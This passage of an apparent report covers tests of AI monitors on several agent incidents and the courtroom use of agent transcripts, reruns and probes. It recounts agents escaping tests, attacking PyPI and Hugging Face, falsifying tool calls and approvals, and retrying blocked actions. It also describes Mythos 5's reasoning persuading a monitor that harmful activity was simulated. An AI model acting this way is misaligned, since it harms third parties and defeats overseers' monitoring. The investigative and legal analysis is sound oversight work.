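Anthropic tested several monitors on the three main incidents. None of these monitors had been active during the exercises. The offline monitor, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 followed by a filter, reads transcripts after the event. The cyber classifiers normally stop users from getting help with attacks, and the auto-mode classifier reviews risky actions in Claude Code.

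| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor, with the reasoning visible | About 1% of actions flagged | Flagged, but only because the model wrote about the harm | About 50% of actions during the attack |
| Offline monitor, with the reasoning removed | About 50% | No flags on tool calls or results | – |
| Cyber classifiers, judging actions alone | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% | Over 40% |
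| Auto-mode classifier | 66% of actions denied | 7% | 55% |

The cyber classifiers fired within the first 7,000 tokens, before any model had acted, because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They look best because a single flag is enough to end a session. But they would have stopped a run that stayed within its limits just as quickly, which is why Anthropic doesn't use them in these tests. Their success is therefore little evidence of whether they can distinguish an attack on PyPI from permitted hacking.

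The auto-mode classifier has to make that distinction, and its results were uneven. The internal research model's run looked much like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, and Anthropic had instructed the classifier not to block those. After three denials in a row, auto mode asks the user what to do. If denials were independent, reaching that point would take an average of about seven actions at Mythos 5's denial rate and 11 at Opus 4.7's. At the internal model's rate, it would take about 3,100, more than twice the length of its run. Real denials probably cluster, so auto mode might have asked the user sooner.

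A recorded transcript also can't show what an agent would have done after being blocked. In a limited number of reruns, Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action, which the classifier also blocked, while Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors catch all these behaviours reliably, but it built them after the incidents, so a new failure will be a harder test for them.

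Mythos 5's reasoning led the offline monitor to treat the environment as simulated and the activity as therefore allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, tool calls and results, the share of actions the monitor flagged rose about fiftyfold.

The text that misled the monitor was also the investigators' main source, since Anthropic describes reading the chain of thought as its primary method. Researchers have more experience interpreting chains of thought and answers to follow-up questions, so Anthropic trusts these more than resampling or interpretability. In July, its staff had accepted the model's account much as the monitor did. They corrected the error because they had six more weeks, when they could question the model thousands of times and change the evidence in front of it. Once they doubted the account, they used its weak points to decide what to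 test. A monitor has to reach its verdict in one reading, so a persuasive false statement can only mislead it.

If the reasoning had been hidden from every monitor, the offline monitor would have missed the incident in the internal research model's run, because the reasoning was the only thing it flagged. A company could instead have the monitor judge each action twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and escalate if either verdict is bad. That would have caught both runs. It would cost up to twice as much and raise more false alarms, so the company would need to measure the cost and the false alarm rate on harmless runs first. It should save the two verdicts separately, because an action that looks dangerous until the agent explains it is a good place for an investigator to start.

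### Checks from outside

Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check Anthropic's reading of it. Checking the reruns and the activations requires access to the model. In July, Anthropic said that it and METR were discussing access to run the models, which METR and Redwood lacked for the main model in the Hugging Face investigation. By September, Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it.

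METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. In October, its researchers published a narrower review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from an internal company report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, but the review does not replace an investigation of the incidents.

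The UK's AI Security Institute separately tested Mythos 5 on a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. An accidental connection therefore can't fully explain the model's behaviour. The rate in this exercise was 21%, though with only 43 runs the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 36%. The single run that ended on PyPI can't provide a rate.

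## Presenting the evidence in court

Suppose a music festival that sold tickets through the ticket company loses its bookings in the deletion and sues the company in a US federal court. The festival's lawyers have the transcript, 200 reruns of the agent, the live monitor's scores, and NLA descriptions of the agent's activations. Before a jury sees any of this, the judge has to decide whether the Federal Rules of Evidence allow it.

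### Relevance, authentication and hearsay

Relevance is the easiest requirement to meet. Evidence is relevant under Rule 401 if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable, and a transcript of the deletion clearly does. Under Rule 403, the judge can still exclude it if the risk of misleading the jury or of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. The company might invoke this rule against a line in the agent's reasoning text such as "they'll never notice", which jurors could take for a human confession.

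The festival must then authenticate the transcript, which means offering enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is the record of that run. The festival can do this under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the system that produced the record and showing that the system produces accurate results. Since 2017, Rules 902(13) and 902(14) have let a qualified person certify a record in writing, which usually avoids calling a witness. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, and Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data, which experts normally verify by comparing hashes.

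The hashes the company sent to its insurer on the first morning would make this step easy, but they show only that the copy matches the original. The transcripts in which OpenAI's agents falsified tool calls would pass the same test, because nobody altered the files afterwards. One criticism of Rule 901(b)(9) is that it confuses authentication with reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay from the Texas Law Review, discusses this criticism and a warning, in a memo to the rule-drafting committee, that abolishing the rule could have unintended consequences for simple machine records.

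Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. But Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion, which excludes assertions made by a machine. In United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado (2015), a federal appeals court considered a Google Earth image on which the program had automatically marked the coordinates of an arrest. The court held that the marker was not hearsay because the program had placed it, though one that a person had placed and labelled would have been hearsay.

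By the same reasoning, an agent's chain of thought is probably not hearsay, although "this looks like a leftover copy" resembles human testimony far more than a set of coordinates does. A Florida lawyer's *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026) similarly argues that AI outputs in general are not testimony and express no human opinion.

A transcript also contains people's words. The engineer's request to free up disk space is an instruction, so it contains no assertion. If the agent read a supplier's email describing "cust-old" as unused, the company could offer the email to show what information the agent had, but would need a hearsay exception to use it as proof that the volume was unused.

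If reasoning text isn't hearsay, the rule that normally protects juries from untested accounts doesn't apply to it. Lawyers could question a copy of the agent, but Mythos 5's answers changed with the wording of the question. Expert witnesses therefore have to do much of the work of testing the agent's account.

### What an expert could testify to

Jurors can read a deletion command, but they need an expert to explain what 200 reruns show. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the test for expert testimony under Rule 702. The expert must be qualified, the method must be reliable, and the testimony must help the jury. The party calling the expert must show that all three requirements are more likely than not met.

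Courts start from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in Daubert v. Merrell Dow when they judge whether a method is reliable. They ask whether anyone has tested it, what its error rate is, whether it has been peer-reviewed and published, whether standards govern its use, and whether experts in the field accept it. Judges have considerable leeway in weighing these factors and can consider others.

The table applies the factors to the festival's evidence. This is the report's own analysis, because no published federal ruling appears to have decided these questions for an AI agent.

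| | Logged transcript | Resampling experiment | Probe score | NLA description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Compare it with logs held elsewhere | Either side can repeat it on the same model version | Run the probe on new labelled examples | Tests cover the reconstruction better than the truth of the words |
| Error rate | Depends on the recorder, and sampling can estimate the gaps | Sampling error is easy to calculate, errors in the rebuilt environment are not | Measurable for the label used in training | Unknown for claims about what a model believed |
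| Published review | Extensive for computer logs | A small, recent literature | A larger literature | Very little |
| Standards | Established for copying and hashing | None specific to agents | None for courtroom use | None |
| Acceptance | High for ordinary logs | Growing | High for monitoring, disputed for deception | Useful for finding leads |
| Probable result | Admitted | Admitted, with an expert | Admitted to show what the monitor registered | Excluded as proof of motive |

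An expert who interprets the transcript must pass the Daubert test, but the transcript itself mostly doesn't have to, because it is a record of events rather than an expert's opinion.

Resampling is the most likely of the other three methods to hold up in court. The expert can report a deletion rate with a margin of error, so the company would probably challenge the rebuilt environment rather than the arithmetic. The expert therefore needs to prove which model version ran and where each tool result came from.

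Some judges may also distrust a method whose output varies. In Matter of Weber (2024), a New York state judge asked Microsoft's Copilot the same investment question on three computers, got three slightly different answers, and counted the variation against Copilot. The criticism was fair because the witness had used Copilot to check a calculation with one correct answer. A resampling expert uses variation to measure how often an agent acts in a certain way, and should explain this difference before the other side raises Weber.

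The festival could use a probe score of 0.97 at 02:13 to prove that the company's own monitor had raised an alarm. It would struggle to use the same score to prove that the agent knew the data was live, because the probe's error rate applies only to the label it was trained to predict.

An NLA description faces the most serious objections, and the company's lawyer would quote Anthropic's doubts about its NLA results on Mythos 5. But Rule 703 lets an expert rely on inadmissible material if experts in the field would reasonably do so. An expert could therefore use an NLA description to choose an experiment, and the jury could hear about the experiment even if the description were excluded.

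The wider field gives courts little to rely on. Staeves and colleagues report that investigators have no established way to analyse many of the traces they find in AI systems. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise treating activation probing and similar techniques as indicators rather than as automatic proof of a cause. They also warn that findings are hardest to get admitted when the investigator had the least access.

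They suggest grading confidence in each claim separately. In their invented case, a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The final report gives high confidence to the claim that poisoned training data was to blame, medium confidence to the path through the firm's systems, and low confidence to the behaviour seen from outside, because the model has since changed. An expert testifying about the ticket company's deletion could likewise be certain about the command, fairly confident about the trigger and doubtful about what the agent knew.

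### The stalled rule on machine-generated evidence

Rule 702 covers witnesses, so a party might try to avoid it by submitting an AI system's conclusions without a witness. For example, the festival could submit an AI analyst's summary of the transcript with no expert to answer for its mistakes. Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by requiring the party to show that the output was based on sufficient facts or data and came from reliable methods, reliably applied to the case, as Stone explains in *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI-Generated Courtroom Evidence*.

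Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 has stalled. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. In June 2026, the Standing Committee above it decided to take no action and sent the proposal back for revision and study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported in August that a mini-conference would follow in the fall. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years.

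Opponents disagreed about what was wrong with the rule. The American Bar Association called it redundant. According to the Proskauer article (Williams, 2026), the Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs. WLF (2026), a legal advocacy group, objected that "machine-generated evidence", taken literally, includes an ordinary computer printout.

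The agent's own transcript would probably fall outside Rule 707, which targets output that amounts to an expert opinion. Until such a rule exists, the company can still object to an AI summary under Rules 403 and 901, or argue that Rule 702 applies anyway. Investigators who want to use AI analysts should plan for a person to check the work and testify about it.

### How much proof is enough

A simple formula explains why evidence that justifies blocking an agent may lose a lawsuit. Let p be the probability that an accusation is true, C the cost of acting on it if it is false, and H the cost of failing to act if it is true. Acting makes sense when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

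p > C / (C + H)

If a mistaken block costs the company $5 of delay and a deleted database costs $500,000, the monitor should block at any probability above 0.001%. In a civil case, the law treats a mistake against either side as about equally bad, so C equals H and the threshold is 50%. Lawyers call this the preponderance of the evidence or the balance of probabilities. For criminal cases, the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take that to mean C is ten times H, the threshold is 91%. Courts don't attach a number to "beyond reasonable doubt", but the formula shows why it must be much higher than the civil standard.

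The alarms in the earlier example, of which 7.5% were real, therefore justified a pause but would not support a judgment against anyone.

Investigators can sometimes convert resampling results into the probability a civil court needs. Suppose the agent deletes the volume in 10% of reruns with the name "cust-old" and 4% with the neutral name "cust-7". If "cust-old" never prevents a deletion, it causes (10 − 4) / 10 = 60% of the deletions that occur under that name, so it more likely than not caused this one. The share exceeds half whenever the name more than doubles the deletion rate. When Daubert returned to the Ninth Circuit in 1995, the court applied this logic to a morning-sickness drug, requiring statistical evidence that it had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

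With 200 reruns of each version, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 5.5, and the company's lawyers would point out that this range includes values below two. With 4,000 reruns of each, the range would narrow to about 2.1–3.0.

### Which cases turn on the agent's reasons

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so nobody has to prove that it had a guilty mind. Some claims depend only on what it did. If the ticket company promised to keep the festival's bookings and lost them, the festival can prove a breach with the contract and the storage provider's log. The log also helps establish the size of the loss.

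A negligence claim also depends on whether a reasonable company would have foreseen this kind of harm and guarded against it. The best evidence shows who created a credential with too much access, who received earlier alarms, and whether anyone had read about the PocketOS deletion. The agent's reasons help define what the company should have foreseen. An attack by the agent on the company's backups to avoid being shut down would have been harder to predict than a misread volume name, which is a familiar risk.

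In many states, if the festival sues the developer over a defective design, it must show that a safer design was feasible. The agent's reasons are more useful here because they suggest what to change. If the agent judges volumes by their names, a safer design might require it to list a volume's contents before deleting anything. Experts can add that step, rerun the agent and count how many deletions still occur.

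In a criminal case, the agent's reasons matter as evidence of a person's intent. If prosecutors accuse the engineer of deliberately using the agent to destroy data, they have to prove that intent beyond reasonable doubt. Reruns help the defence if the agent chooses "cust-old" without any hint from the engineer, and they help the prosecution if it deletes the volume only when its memory files contain a note from the engineer.

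### Benavides v. Tesla

The closest decided case about a machine's logs involved a Tesla Model S. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving the car in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's 45 mph limit, and was going 62 mph when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked vehicle, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

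The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked vehicle. It gave no audible warning of them and never applied its emergency brakes. About 1.65 seconds before the collision, Autopilot shut itself off and displayed a visual alert.

After a crash, a Tesla normally compiles a "snapshot" of its data and sends it to the company, which can turn it into a video of what the software detected. The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data and the video in May 2023. Tesla searched its servers using two identifiers, found no snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla.

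Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a self-described hacker working for the plaintiffs found the data while at a Starbucks. According to an extract in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* (2025), this took minutes, and the data was marked for deletion.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding and trying to destroy the snapshot, and asked for judgment in their favour without a trial on liability. Judge Beth Bloom refused in the same court's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). She found that Tesla had been negligent but was not persuaded that it had acted deliberately, and noted that the plaintiffs now had everything they had asked for, with three months left before trial. Tesla had to pay their related legal and expert costs. *Plaintiffs' Expert Says Tesla Deleted Data From Crashed Car*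 (Bolado, 2025) reports that an expert nevertheless told the jury in July that Tesla had deleted data after the crash.

The plaintiffs succeeded because the police had kept a second copy. Police can't collect a hosted agent the way they can collect a crashed car, so the provider may hold the only complete record. Outsiders also need to test any search of that record, because Tesla's search failed even though the data was there.

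The court's treatment of expert evidence is encouraging for resampling. Alan Moore, an expert for the plaintiffs, used the car's logs to show that McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" in three months. A strikeout disables Autopilot for the rest of a drive after repeated warnings about inattention, but McGee often got Autopilot back by stopping and putting the car in Park. Moore argued that a one-week suspension would have prevented the crash. Tesla objected that longer suspensions would also have changed when the later strikeouts happened, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off that day.

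Bloom called this argument persuasive but let the jury decide how much weight to give Moore's opinion, because expert testimony must be reliable but need not be certain. Bloom did find some of Moore's other opinions unreliable. Moore had to speculate about a driver nobody could rerun. An expert on an AI agent can add the missing safeguard by rerunning the agent hundreds of times, and would face difficult questions for not trying.

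Only the claims of defective design and failure to warn reached trial, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025). Moore did not claim that the emergency brakes should have triggered. The plaintiffs could therefore win by showing that Tesla's design let an inattentive driver keep using Autopilot, and they did not have to explain why the software hadn't braked.

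In August 2025 the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility for the fatal Autopilot crash, according to Parameter's *Federal Judge Upholds $243M Autopilot Crash Verdict*. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports awards of $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Florida requires "clear and convincing" evidence for punitive damages, a standard between the usual civil standard and the criminal one. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Tesla was expected to appeal.

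### When missing records count against the developer

European claimants will soon have more help with missing records. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. The festival couldn't recover its business losses under the directive, but a family could claim if a paid AI assistant deleted its photographs.

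The family would first have to present enough evidence to make its claim plausible. The court could then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets, and to present it in an understandable form. The directive also lets the court presume facts that the family would struggle to prove:

- The court presumes a defect if the developer doesn't disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.
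- If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes whatever the family has shown to be likely, whether that is the defect, the causal link or both.

A developer that has the transcript and refuses to hand it over therefore risks losing on the question of defect. The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the developer's disposal, so it doesn't cover a transcript that was never kept. The directive's recitals say that a product without legally required logging can trigger the presumption that applies when safety rules are broken. But the AI Act's logging duties don't start until December 2027 and probably wouldn't cover a photo assistant even then, so the family would have to rely on the other presumptions.

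Missing logs would hurt the developer most when it tried to defend itself. It can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by proving that someone in the family asked the assistant to delete everything from 2019, but it needs the transcript to prove that.

### The danger of trusting the machine

The directive's presumptions favour the person who can't inspect the system, whereas English criminal law has a presumption that favours whoever relies on the computer's output. Courts in England and Wales assume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. Prosecutors once had to prove that it was, but Parliament abolished that requirement in 1999.

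British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in Post Office branches of offences such as theft and false accounting. The cases relied on shortfalls in branch accounts shown by Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Defendants who were sure no money was missing needed evidence of a fault in Horizon, but the error records belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office, and the Post Office itself brought most of the prosecutions. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs that could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

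The presumption remained in force after these judgments. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing it in criminal cases only. Lawyers and computer scientists had already proposed that the party relying on a system should first have to disclose the system's known errors and audit records, so that the other side has something to test.

The same thing could happen with an agent. Suppose a log shows that the engineer's account approved the deletion, but the agent also had access to that account. A court that presumes the log is right will blame the engineer. To show otherwise, the engineer would need the developer's records of similar agents falsifying approvals.

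American courts have no identical presumption, but a certificate under Rule 902(13) can have a similar effect in practice. The other side may object to the certificate, but it has little basis for doing so if it has never seen the system's error records.

### What California has to prove against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law. Both claims are civil, so the state only has to show that its case is more likely true than not.

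To prove a fraudulent practice, the state must show that OpenAI's claims about safety were likely to deceive the public. It doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer believed the claims. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own report, including the fact that staff let the run continue after the June 27 alert.

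Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The gap proves deception only if OpenAI led people to think the public list was complete and both counts are based on the same definition of losing control.

The nuisance claim looks harder to prove. The state has to show that OpenAI knowingly helped to create a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. Hugging Face is one company, and the intruders accessed five customer datasets there. A court can also order a nuisance abated only if the danger still exists, and the attack ended in July. The state will probably point to the other incidents, including access to foreign government health databases, and OpenAI will probably point to the containment measures it has introduced since.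 In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson says that the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which is a claim about what people at OpenAI knew or should have known. METR and Redwood's conclusion that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored therefore matters less to the case than staff messages and earlier alarms. Reruns could show that the models were always likely to attack, but not that anyone at OpenAI knew it in June. The agents' reasoning text may still matter, because if agents were openly describing their own conduct as out of bounds weeks before the attack, the state can ask why no monitor was reading it.

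The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be at most $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication as a separate violation, and a million such communications would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion per defendant. The court orders Bonta wants would govern how OpenAI tests its models, so they could affect the company more than a $400,000 penalty would.

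Four nonprofits filed a parallel suit that month against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites several of the same kinds of incident, including the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs suing under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they lost money or property through the practice they complain of.

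Bonta says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted summaries. A lawsuit gives the state stronger ways to obtain the rest, including sworn testimony and court orders to produce documents. The state could also ask for access to the encrypted prototype that METR and Redwood's investigators could not run.
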